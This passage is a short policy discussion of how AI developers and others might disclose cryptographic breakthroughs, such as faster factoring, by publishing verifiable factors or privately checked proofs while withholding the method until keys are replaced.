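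AI developers have published rules for reporting software flaws, but none appears to have a separate public policy for cryptographic results. The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw would often be too short for these results, because a company can repair its own program, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years and involves everyone who relies on it. Keeping a discovery secret indefinitely would also be dangerous, because people would go on trusting keys that no longer protect them.

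Factoring offers an unusually good way to warn people of a danger without revealing how to exploit it. Someone who discovered a much faster method could publish the factors of a challenge number and withhold the method. Anyone could check the factors and would know that keys of that length were unsafe. The discoverer could give the details privately to NIST and the organisations that maintain encryption software, then publish them once people had replaced the affected keys.

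A theoretical result is harder to disclose without revealing the method, because the proof that a fast method exists may also explain how it works. A standards body could check a formal proof in private and announce only the conclusion. This would delay cryptographers' study of the proof, so it would make sense only for results that threaten systems in use.
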